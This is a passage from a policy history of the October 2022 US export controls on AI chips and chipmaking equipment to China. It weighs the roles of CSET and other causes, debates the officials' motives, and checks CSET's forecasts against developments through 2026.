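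Layton also drew attention to memory chips, for which Khan's plan set no separate limits. She co-founded China Tech Threat, an advocacy group, and wanted BIS to put two memory makers, YMTC and CXMT, on the Entity List along with SMIC. By her account, in 2020 YMTC was making NAND chips with 64 layers, half as many as the most advanced products, and CXMT was making DRAM at 19 nm and planned to reach 17 nm. The October 2022 rule set its limits at 128 layers for NAND and 18 nm for DRAM, just beyond what Layton said the two companies could make. She did not propose these figures, but concern about YMTC and CXMT explains them more naturally than CSET's work on logic and AI chips does.

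### Pressure from Congress and the Pentagon

Congress had been pushing for tighter controls before CSET existed. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that needed new controls. In November 2019, a month before Khan's first memo, the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer wrote to the commerce secretary about the department's progress. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* noted that Commerce had not named any technologies by early 2021, more than two years after the law passed.

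This pressure made it politically safer for an administration to act, since both parties were already complaining about delay. But Congress left the departments to choose which technologies to control, and the law's categories could have covered biotechnology or quantum computing as easily as chips.

The Pentagon was a less consistent advocate. By 2022 it supported the NSC in the argument over AI chips, but Layton reported that chip companies had earlier sought its help to weaken and delay the Huawei rules. Its later support for a ban was not inevitable, because the Pentagon buys chips from the same American companies that sell to China and so has an interest in their revenue as well as in keeping their products from the Chinese military.

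### The hypersonics case

In April 2021, three months after Biden took office, the Washington Post's *China builds advanced weapons systems using American chip technology* (2021) gave supporters of stricter controls a vivid example. It described a supercomputer at a secret military site in southwest China that simulated heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The Chinese company Phytium had designed the computer's chips with American software, and TSMC had made them in Taiwan. The software came from Cadence and Synopsys, according to the Financial Times' *US adds Chinese supercomputing companies to export blacklist*. TSMC denied that its products had ended up in weapons systems and said it knew of none meant for military use, Taiwan News reported.

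The Commerce Department put Phytium and six other Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List the next day. Several agencies have to approve a listing, so officials had almost certainly begun work on this one before the article appeared. The article probably influenced Congress and the public more than it influenced the people writing the controls.

Phytium had bought the software and chips legally. The military site, the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, had been on the Entity List for more than 20 years, but Phytium presented itself as a commercial company. A report quoted in the University of Colorado Boulder's *CNSI director weighs China's use of supercomputers* (2021) said such trade is hard to regulate because the same chips can run a commercial data centre or a military supercomputer. CSET's *Silicon Twist* showed the same weakness in controls on particular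 buyers 14 months later, when officials already had a prominent example that did not come from CSET.

Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Cotton used the case to ask for much broader rules. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, included in the committee's *McCaul, Cotton Ask Administration to Restrict Sale of Chip-Making Software to China*, they argued that selling advanced technology to any Chinese organisation amounted to delivering it to the military. They wanted licences for all sales of EDA software to China and a foreign direct product rule for every Chinese company that designed chips at 14 nm or below, so that TSMC would need American permission to make those chips.

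The letter came 18 months before the October 2022 rule and anticipated several of its features, including its national scope, its use of the foreign direct product rule and a limit around 14 nm. It also reflected an argument about military-civil fusion that conflicted with CSET's civilian exception. But the letter covered chips designed by Chinese companies, so a Chinese phone maker would have lost its supply of 14 nm processors, while a Chinese AI company could have kept buying Nvidia's chips. The October rule restricted sales of Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China and largely left phone processors alone.

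The China Project's *Alibaba's silicon chip in the age of hypersonic missiles* reports that TSMC stopped making Phytium's chips after the listing, even though the foreign direct product rule did not formally apply to Phytium. Software was harder to withhold, and the South China Morning Post's *US software fuels China's military research, despite Washington ban* describes a Chinese hypersonics study that used an American aerodynamics program despite the restrictions.

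Phytium was also the latest of several supercomputer cases. BIS had listed several of China's national supercomputing centres in 2015, and in 2019 it listed the supercomputer developer Sugon, which forced the American chip firm AMD to leave a joint venture with Sugon. These cases explain the supercomputer part of the October 2022 rule well. One of BIS's stated reasons, quoted in *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, was that advanced computing improves "calculations in weapons design and testing". Simulations of heat and drag usually need very precise numbers, which fits the rule's use of 64-bit calculation to define a supercomputer.

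Concerns about weapons simulation do less to explain the limits on AI chips. Phytium designs general-purpose processors, while AI developers mostly use other kinds of chips and lower-precision arithmetic. A government worried only about weapons simulation could have imposed only the supercomputer controls.

### Which features these causes explain

The table sets the main causes against the features of the October 2022 rule.

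| Cause | Date | What it helps to explain | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian Jinhua listing | 2018 | Cutting off a fab's equipment, limits on American staff, acting before allies | Covering every advanced fab, AI chips |
| Pressure on the Netherlands | 2019 | Interest in allied controls on lithography | The American limits on other machines, AI chips |
| Huawei measures | 2019–2020 | The foreign direct product rule | The performance limits, the ban on civilian sales |
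| SMIC listing | 2020 | A node limit and a presumption of denial for a Chinese fab | The wider limit of 16/14 nm, AI chips |
| Concern about YMTC and CXMT | 2020 | The limits on memory fabs | Logic and AI chips |
| NSCAI report | March 2021 | Equipment controls, a performance threshold for AI chips | Acting alone, the ban on AI chips, the largest possible lead |
| Phytium and the letter to Raimondo | April 2021 | The supercomputer controls, the move away from controls on particular buyers | The limits on American AI chips, the new equipment list |

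None of these causes explains the limit on how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips, or the detailed definitions of the eleven deposition machines. Neither appears in CSET's papers, and both look like the work of technical staff in government.

### Equipment controls without CSET

If CSET had never existed, the United States would probably still have restricted chipmaking equipment. Before CSET published its first paper, the US government had already seen a fab fail without foreign machines and had decided that EUV was too important to sell to China. In 2020, CSIS recommended a ban on equipment for Chinese companies, and both parties in Congress wanted tougher export controls. The NSCAI would also still have existed, with Matheny as a member.

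The controls might have looked quite different, however, because the easiest course was to keep listing companies one at a time. In September 2020, the consultancy Eurasia Group named SMIC, YMTC and CXMT as possible future targets, according to Layton's summary. Listing them would have covered most of China's advanced fabs at the time. But a listing applies only to the companies it names, so it would not have covered a new company founded by a local government. A limit on any fab at 16 nm or below avoids this problem.

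Officials could have worked that out from experience with SMIC. The case for CSET's importance is that the government had few people who could turn the general idea into a workable rule. The NSCAI found in 2021 that the Commerce, Treasury and State Departments lacked the technical and analytical capacity to design good controls on new technologies, and recommended that they get help from federally funded research centres. Without CSET, officials would have depended more on those centres, on the Energy and Defense Departments, and on the equipment companies.

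The companies knew the machines best, but they would lose sales under almost any rule. Layton classed SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, as opposed to new restrictions. CSET offered technical detail without that commercial interest. Without CSET, the equipment controls would therefore most likely have come later or been narrower, with more gaps that favoured American suppliers. How much later is hard to estimate. The main facts about the market were already public, and a few capable engineers could probably have assembled a usable list within months once the White House asked for one.

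Several of the other causes were not fully independent of CSET, because its work had spread by 2021. The NSCAI cited it, and McCaul and Cotton wrote after CSET had briefed Congress. Without CSET, some of these other sources of pressure would have been weaker. But the Fujian Jinhua listing and the Dutch campaign both came before CSET's papers and concerned equipment, so there is more doubt about the design and timing of the controls than about whether they would have happened.

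### A ban on AI chips without CSET's former researchers

The ban on AI chips is harder to attribute to other causes. Of the proposals from 2020 and 2021, only AEI's plan to end all semiconductor trade would clearly have stopped Nvidia from selling to ordinary Chinese companies. The NSCAI wanted reports and certificates. ITIF opposed the United States acting alone, and the industry associations opposed new restrictions in general. Doug O'Laughlin of the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis told The Wire China that one of the biggest surprises in 2022 was that the United States would not be selling AI chips to China "at all".

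CSET's papers had not proposed it either, so any influence must have come through the centre's former researchers in the White House. If other appointees had held the posts of Chhabra, Buchanan, Khan and Matheny, McGuire would still have been there, and the Pentagon would still have wanted to keep advanced processors from the Chinese military. Military-civil fusion and the Phytium case would still have given officials a reason to distrust civilian exceptions. The Cold War record also suggests that controls tend to spread. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how officials repeatedly widened their lists because they could not separate the Soviet military from the civilian economy.

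The Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative were on the other side. Raimondo said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". The remark is an imperfect guide to her position in 2022, because she made it two years after the rule and had pressed allies hard to match American controls. Still, a White House office with less interest in the subject might well have accepted a compromise with these agencies. One option was the NSCAI report's proposal for sales reports and limits on abusive uses, to which officials could have added the supercomputer controls.

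Biden might have imposed the ban anyway, since he told his staff to be aggressive and sided with the NSC when the departments disagreed. But he could choose only among the options his staff developed, and the ban needed officials who expected AI to advance quickly and were willing to defend an unpopular proposal for months. The ban in October 2022 therefore seems to have depended much more on who held those posts than the equipment controls did.

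This does not show that CSET as an institution caused the ban. Without CSET, Chhabra could still have returned to the NSC and might have pushed for the same policy with McGuire's help. The biggest loss to the ban's supporters would have been Khan's technical knowledge.

Even without any of the four, a ban would probably have followed within a year or two. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and its success would have made the argument for restricting AI chips much easier to win. But Chinese companies could have bought large numbers of H100s before that later ban.

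## Whether the motive was AI risk, military advantage or economic rivalry

Biden officials said publicly that they restricted chips and chipmaking equipment to hold back China's military. Some critics think the real purpose was to slow China's economy and keep American companies ahead. Others trace the policy to fears about advanced AI, which they say longtermists brought into the White House.

Fear of AI can mean two different things. Many longtermists worry that developers will lose control of a very capable system, or that competing countries will neglect safety in the rush to build one. Officials in Washington more often worry that a rival will build it first. Both groups expect AI to become extremely powerful, but people who fear a Chinese victory will want to win the race, while those who fear accidents may want to slow it down.

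### The reasons given in the rule

In the rule's background section, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave military and human rights reasons. It said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions and to improve autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It said China was also using them to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to track its citizens with AI surveillance tools. The bureau justified the limits on chipmaking by citing an April 2021 forecast by US intelligence agencies that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within ten years.

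The law partly explains this emphasis on weapons. BIS used its power over support for foreign weapons programmes to restrict the help Americans could give Chinese fabs. Commercial rivalry would not have justified using that power, so BIS had to connect advanced chips to weapons programmes. It argued that faster chips can handle the calculations needed to model nuclear explosions, and that military-civil fusion made it hard for Americans to know what their work would contribute to. Officials may have been sincere about weapons, but they would have had to give much the same justification whatever their other motives.

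In the background section, BIS noted that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and said it wanted to limit China's ability to "further develop AI" for purposes contrary to American interests. It did not mention accidents, loss of control or unsafe races, and it did not list protecting American companies among its aims.

### The reasons in CSET's papers

CSET's papers contain all three kinds of reason. In 2020, Khan and Flynn argued that democracies would be safer if China kept relying on them for advanced chips, because of what its government might do with weapons and surveillance. They also argued on economic grounds in that paper, presenting equipment controls as an answer to China's "market-distorting subsidies" and expecting the controls to move fab capacity to the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. In the January 2021 brief, Khan similarly wanted to stop China from building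 chip capacity "against market forces".

Khan made the argument about AI safety in his proposal for monitoring AI chips. One reason he gave for refusing sales to a particular buyer was unsafe development that could start a "race to the bottom." If a developer depends on foreign chips, the supplying countries can withhold them when it cuts corners on safety, so its competitors feel less pressure to do the same.

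A government can threaten to withhold chips only while the customer can still buy them. The October 2022 rule ended sales of the best AI chips to everyone in China, so a Chinese laboratory could not regain access by being careful. The rule therefore left out the part of Khan's plan closest to longtermist concerns about AI.

A safety-minded official could still have supported the ban on the grounds that a country with a large lead can spend more time testing its systems, because its rivals are unlikely to overtake it in the meantime. This argument differs from Khan's, and officials have not used it to explain the decision.

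### A race for artificial general intelligence

According to Chivvis and Hsia's history for the Carnegie Endowment, Biden officials saw technology restrictions as essential to winning the race to artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The officials believed that AI, quantum computing and biotechnology were close to breakthroughs that would disproportionately benefit the first countries to achieve them. One former official compared the wider effort to keep large groups of advanced chips in trusted countries to "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers".

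Tarun Chhabra's account supports this. He told Schneider in 2025 that developing language models had been "a big focus" when the controls went into place. Nuclear modelling and weapons design, he said, were "the easiest thing for people to understand at the time". China did use chips for those purposes, he added, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect. Schneider guessed that such work used 0.5 to 2 per cent of the chips.

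This admission, from the official whom former colleagues credit most for the policy, suggests that the administration's most prominent public reason was not its most important one. But Chhabra's deeper reason was also largely military. He argued that Chinese technology companies could no longer refuse to help the state's security agencies, and that if cloud companies already provided those agencies with computing and cybersecurity, they would provide AI as well. Chhabra now works for Anthropic, but he had already mentioned language models in public a week before the rule.

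These officials shared the longtermists' expectation that AI could soon transform the world. There is much less evidence that they shared the fear of AI accidents. Chivvis and Hsia write that the administration added AI safety to its efforts to establish guardrails with China only late in its term. If preventing an unsafe race had been a main purpose of the controls, officials would probably have raised the subject with Beijing sooner. But relations were poor in 2022 and China was reluctant to discuss even military accidents, so the delay is only moderate evidence about what officials wanted.

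### The case for an economic motive

Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, rejects the military explanation. "That's a nice lie people in DC have told themselves," he told The Wire China. He argued that the Chinese military would use AI as it wished whether or not Nvidia could sell its H20 chip in China. In his view, the controls were aimed at ordinary consumer and business uses of AI.

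Ball is right that a general ban is a poor way to keep chips from an army that needs only a few thousand of them. The ban mainly affects companies that want to buy far more, and most of their customers are civilians. But he was not in the Biden administration, and a policy's effect does not establish its motive. Officials who expected the most advanced AI models to become military tools had a military reason to hold back the companies that train them, even if those companies were selling consumer products such as shopping assistants at the time.

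Other evidence also suggests an economic motive. Biden's reported instruction to "go for the jugular" concerned economic and technological competition with China in general. *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the controls as deliberately blurring the line between military confrontation and economic competition, and says they aimed to protect American technological leadership and hinder Chinese military use of AI. The CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed two months before the rule, paid for new fabs in the United States.

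The departments most concerned with trade and business resisted broad controls, while the Pentagon supported them. BIS left most of the ordinary chip trade alone, but it restricted sales by American companies. China accounted for 21 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2022, according to The Wire China. A government seeking mainly commercial advantage would probably have done more to spare its exporters.

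Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, said the United States had consistently denied China's claim that it used export controls as economic leverage. The second Trump administration did use them that way. In May 2025 it restricted chip design software after China suspended exports of rare earths, and lifted the restrictions in July after Beijing agreed to resume some sales. It later let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 chip in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds, an arrangement Trump described in openly commercial terms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft*.

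Biden's advisers, by contrast, did not want to trade the controls away. Jake Sullivan told The Wire China in 2025 that they "should not be up for negotiation". His statement counts against the idea that the controls began as a bargaining tool. But it is consistent with Ball's view that they were meant to hold back Chinese industry, because a government with that aim would also refuse to bargain.

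The evidence best fits a policy meant to keep the United States ahead in a technology that officials expected to decide military power. Officials also welcomed the economic advantage of that lead, and those who saw AI as a general-purpose technology may not have tried to separate it from the military advantage.

### Jacobin's case against the longtermists

In a 2023 Jacobin article, Jacob Davis argued that longtermists had pressed the White House for years to be tougher on China because they feared advanced AI in the hands of authoritarian governments. He began with the NSCAI, whose members included Jason Matheny and whose chair was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whom Davis linked to longtermism. CSET's researchers then published the case for controls, and some took government posts where they could act on it. Davis also found the reasons given in the rule very similar to CSET's.

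The AI risk explanation has some support. Matheny had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a longtermist research centre at Oxford, and had called human survival a neglected subject in government. Carrick Flynn had been assistant director of a centre for AI governance there before he wrote about export controls at CSET.

But Davis dated the NSCAI's report to 2019, although the recommendations he quoted are from 2021. The report came out after CSET's main papers and cited Khan's brief. Davis's chronology puts the commission's call for controls before those papers, which makes CSET seem less important than it does with the correct date. Davis also quoted the commission's advice to stay at least two generations ahead of China, an aim the Biden administration had dropped by the time of the rule.

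Davis named Khan and Kevin Wolf as the most significant advocates of restrictions to emerge from CSET, apart from Matheny. But Wolf was already an established expert from his years at the Commerce Department, and Davis himself said that Wolf joined the centre only in February 2022. Biden may already have approved the controls by then. Davis also left out Chhabra, who played a central part in the policy.

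Davis quoted the rule's passage on supercomputers, weapons design and surveillance as evidence that CSET influenced the text. The government had given similar reasons in 2015, before CSET existed, when it listed Chinese supercomputing centres over suspected nuclear weapons work. Export control officials would also probably be concerned about weapons design whatever their philosophy.

The argument is weakest on motive. Matheny and Flynn had clear longtermist connections, but Matheny left the White House before officials finished the rule, and Flynn was not one of the CSET researchers who went there. Davis's evidence about Khan consists of Khan's papers, testimony and jobs, and someone worried only about the Chinese military could have done the same work.

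Davis was more careful in 2023 than in 2024. In 2023, Davis allowed that longtermists might only have approved of the policy and followed it closely, without directly producing it. In 2024, Davis wrote in Jacobin that CSET members and alumni in the White House were "ideally situated to dictate the contents of the controls". The long dispute with the Treasury and other departments makes it unlikely that anyone on the NSC staff could dictate them.

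### The debate within effective altruism

A week after the controls came out, poppinfresh (2022), a pseudonymous member of the EA Forum, asked in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* how they would affect existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. The writer did not reach an answer. The controls might make war more likely, because two countries that trade less have less to lose by fighting, or less likely, if the risk of war is highest when one power is about to overtake another and the controls postpone that moment. The writer also worried that rising tension could prevent cooperation on pandemics and climate change.

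The post quoted Gregory Allen's judgement that the Biden administration "believes the hype about the transformative potential of AI". Allen wrote this before ChatGPT's release, so it supports Chhabra's later account of what officials had in mind. The post's writer was surprised by how strong the rules were and how little anyone had discussed their wider effects. That is evidence against a campaign across the whole movement, though a few people in Washington could have worked on the controls without telling the forum's users.

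One reply to *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* praised the officials' competence. The commenter thought someone in government had worked out how to do the most damage to China's AI and chip industries with the least harm to everyone else, but did not claim the policy as a success for effective altruism. Others in the movement have seen an advantage in export controls because they slow Chinese AI without directly speeding up American AI.

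The same forum discussed the Jacobin article in 2023. The member who posted it saw a conundrum for a movement that wants both safe AI and peace between the great powers. In the most detailed reply, a commenter agreed that CSET had been "a major contributor" to the controls and found the increased tension "fairly concerning". The commenter thought that whether CSET's contribution was good probably depended on one's views about existential risk from AI. The commenter gave no evidence of CSET's role, so this agreement with Davis adds little support for the claim.

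The same commenter rejected Davis's claim that the controls had devastated supply chains. China had perhaps 10 per cent of the chip market or less, and most fabs elsewhere had spare capacity. Memory chip makers were earning less because of an ordinary downturn.

Other members disagreed about whether Davis had identified the right people. One argued that Schmidt had never endorsed longtermism and saw AI much like the atomic bomb, as a dangerous technology that the United States should develop before its rivals. Another thought Davis's description was fair, because Schmidt had warned about existential risk and his philanthropy had supported organisations in the movement. A third said longtermists should not disown people whenever their actions look harmful, since several organisations with longtermist origins were now competing in the AI race.

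The argument about Schmidt shows that a person's concern about AI reveals little about their reasons for restricting China. A longtermist may support chip controls to gain time for safety research, while a nationalist may support them to help the United States beat China. Members of the movement have also disagreed about CSET. Some remember it as a calming influence that corrected exaggerated claims about Chinese AI, while others regard its work on export controls as plainly hawkish.

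### Political attacks in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Congress was considering the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. Tripp Mickle and Cade Metz reported in The New York Times (2025) that Nvidia attacked the proposal as the work of left-wing "A.I. doomers", a label with roots in effective altruism. The company stood to make as much as $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year. The measure's Senate sponsor, Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, defended it as an "America First amendment".

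Allen answered Nvidia with an economic argument in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. He said that TSMC could not make enough Nvidia chips to meet demand, so every chip sold to China would have been one fewer for customers elsewhere. This argument for export controls does not depend on the risk of human extinction.

Trump administration officials made broader attacks on the movement. In October 2025, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the effective altruism and AI safety lobby had traditionally been allied with the left and was angry about losing influence (Fortune, 2025). The following month, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by effective altruist billionaires. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on research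 by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion in spending on AI risk to a small group of donors.

An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI had enormous potential as well as "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum held this view. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that Weiss-Blatt's map showed hundreds of separate groups and that most people worried about jobs, bias and cheating. If Adelstein is right about public opinion, the donors' warnings about extinction cannot explain much of the distrust. Sacks's claim was also about public opinion, so it does little to explain a rule that officials had prepared in secret.

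In early March 2026, Sacks pointed out in a post that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative outlet. Later that month, after leaving his government job, he brought chips into the argument, saying on a podcast that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in which companies would need Washington's approval to release new models or to sell GPUs "anywhere in the world". He called this regulatory capture, because large companies could cope with such rules more easily than new ones, but allowed that Anthropic's motives might be ideological, the outlet reported.

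The phrase "anywhere in the world" fits the worldwide framework for AI chip sales that Biden's officials issued in January 2025 much better than it fits the October 2022 controls on China. Sacks had called for the repeal of the 2025 framework while agreeing that the United States should stop the illegal diversion of advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner also blurred the difference between the two policies when it linked Ben Buchanan to the chip restrictions and then reported that the Trump administration had "rescinded the rule restricting chip exports". The rescinded rule was the 2025 framework. In July 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, still said that the most advanced chips should not go to China.

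Some Republicans also supported strict controls, and they did not need longtermist arguments to do so. Matt Pottinger, who served in Trump's first White House, warned Congress that selling H200 chips would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization". In 2026 the Trump administration also moved towards checking AI models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access to their models, and compared the arrangement to Biden's.

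Critics on the left have meanwhile focused on the technology industry. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) argues that Silicon Valley uses the rivalry with China to protect itself from regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes companies using the same story to promote military partnerships, looser rules and export controls.

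## How CSET's forecasts compare with what happened

CSET's researchers both recommended export controls and predicted their effects, and those predictions can be checked against the record since October 2022. A correct forecast is evidence that the analysis behind it was sound, but not that officials used that analysis when they wrote the rule, since they could have ignored a good forecast or acted on a bad one.

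Most of the forecasts were also conditional. In 2020 Khan and Flynn wrote that China would find it "nearly impossible" to develop or maintain advanced fabs if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all denied it the equipment. The three countries never fully did so. A failed forecast may therefore mean that CSET was wrong, or only that governments adopted a weaker policy than the one it described.

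| CSET's forecast | Condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No commercial Chinese EUV scanner before 2031 at the earliest | EUV machines stay restricted | Holding, though China has a prototype |
| Chinese immersion scanners will take years to reach mass production | None stated | Holding |
| China's advanced fab capacity will freeze or shrink | All supplying countries refuse equipment to Chinese fabs | Wrong, but the condition was not met |
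| Equipment makers will lose sales briefly and little in the long run | New fabs open elsewhere instead of in China | Sales to China rose; the long run is undecided |
| American restraint will help bring in the Dutch and Japanese | The United States restricts its own machines too | Mostly right, but their controls are weaker than CSET wanted |
| Chinese buyers could get around chip controls by renting computing power | Cloud services stay uncontrolled | Right |

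### The allied agreement and the rules of 2023 and 2024

In January 2023, less than four months after the US controls, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. The three governments did not publish the terms. Japan has controlled 23 categories of equipment since July 2023, including machines for lithography, etching, deposition and inspection, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. The Dutch rules took effect that September and require licences for the more advanced immersion scanners. ASML could still deliver many of these machines until the end of 2023.

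Khan had wanted a presumption of denial for all immersion scanners going to Chinese fabs. The consultancy SemiAnalysis complained at the time, in *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, that the new measures left the biggest gaps open. One gap is still open, because some Chinese fabs can buy ASML's NXT:1980Di, an immersion scanner that can make 7 nm chips, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

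Chinese fabs used the delay to stockpile, importing about 180 deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines between 2021 and 2024. DUV machines include immersion scanners and their simpler predecessors. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that ASML sold most of its immersion scanners to China in 2024. Governments had barred only particular Chinese companies from buying many of these machines, so other companies could order them freely. Chris McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that advanced Chinese fabs could still get allied tools, components and servicing (McGuire 2025).

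The chip limits also had a gap, because the 2022 rule covered only chips that met both of its thresholds. Nvidia reduced the speed of the A100's links from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. It later made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. Both chips kept nearly all the computing power that matters for AI training, so for about a year Chinese companies could legally buy close substitutes for the banned chips. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

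The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test. It added a test for performance relative to chip area, to stop companies from avoiding the limits by combining many small chips. The changes took effect on 17 November, and further updates were expected at least once a year, according to press reports cited in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its computing power is about half the 2022 limit, but its memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it useful for running trained AI models.

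In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and controlled more kinds of equipment. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including many Chinese toolmakers.

### Reversals and new rules since 2025

The Biden administration's last large measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences for AI chips going to most of the world. It exempted only 18 close allies from the main restrictions (ITIF, *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, 2025). Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). That month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

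A separate measure from January 2025 is still in effect. It requires chip factories to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. In 2024, TSMC had discovered that it was making parts of Huawei's AI processors for a customer that appeared to be independent.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, which stopped sales there. In July the administration reversed its position and promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

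In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Weeks later it suspended the measure for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension is due to end on 9 November 2026 unless the government extends it (BIS, 2025).

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. By the measure in the 2022 rule, the H200 has more than three times the computing power that had triggered a presumption of denial. A January 2026 rule put the policy into effect by making applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips subject to case-by-case review, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a product's shipments to China may not exceed half its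 shipments to American customers, and Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Chinese companies had meanwhile been renting restricted chips in other countries. In 2021 Khan warned that cloud computing was a "backdoor" around chip controls and proposed checks on large purchases. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how firms such as Megaspeed International later built data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

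The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) clarified that companies with Chinese headquarters or parents need licences for the chips wherever they are. The requirement still did not cover companies that only rented the chips.

The rule of 19 November 2026 covers rented computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold is 12 million on the scale BIS uses for single chips, equal to about 2,400 A100s or 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires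 licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The Treasury led the opposition to strict controls in 2022 but helped write this rule, which suggests that a department's position on chips depends a good deal on who runs it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. McGuire took this as a sign that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department had pressed for the rule for months and that Commerce had stood in the way.

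As of early December 2026, American policy restricts chip rentals more than the 2022 rule did and chip sales less. Nvidia still cannot sell its newest chips to China, but BIS considers applications to export the H200. The Netherlands bans exports of EUV machines to China and requires export licenses for the more advanced immersion scanners. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would press Japan and the Netherlands to match American equipment controls, but neither chamber had held a floor vote on it by August.

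### Chinese lithography

In December 2019 Khan predicted that China "very likely" would not build a competitive lithography industry within ten years. In its January 2021 brief, CSET estimated that China would not have commercial EUV machines for at least a decade and might never have them. Neither ten-year period has ended, but the evidence so far supports both forecasts.

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) announced its 28 nm immersion scanner in 2023, at least a year late, and has never deployed it, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. The most advanced machine SMEE sells is still a 90 nm model without immersion, the same class that CSET described in 2021. A second company, Yuliangsheng, has a 28 nm prototype that SMIC has reportedly tested, though outsiders know little about the scale of the tests.

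Sales figures are consistent with this. In July 2025 CSET compared equipment makers' shares of the world market in 2019 and 2024, and found that China had gained almost no share in lithography. SMEE's best result was 4 per cent of the market for i-line machines, an old type that fabs use for less advanced chips. The figures come from the research firm TechInsights, which collects revenue data from the companies and fills gaps with public information and modelling. They would exclude any machine that a Chinese company developed only for its own use, and market share lags behind technical progress.

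China's progress on EUV is closer to a surprise. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a government-backed Chinese project had built a prototype that produces EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used ASML's history in two ways to estimate how far China is from commercial production.

One method compares machines. The group judged the prototype roughly equal to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008. TSMC began commercial 5 nm production with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later, so the same interval from 2025 would end between 2037 and 2039. The other method compares whole industries. Organised EUV development began in the United States in 1997, 23 years before TSMC's 5 nm production. Adding 23 years to a Chinese start date of 2015 or 2021 gives 2038 or 2044. For immersion scanners capable of 7 nm, the two methods give dates from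 2032 to 2038.

These estimates rely on a single company's experience, and small judgements about which machines are comparable change the result by years. China can also avoid ASML's dead ends, such as its early work with xenon as an EUV light source, but ASML could test its machines with the world's best chipmakers. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects China to have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones by 2030. This would still be compatible with CSET's EUV forecast, because ASML had pre-commercial EUV machines about 13 years before its customers used EUV in commercial production.

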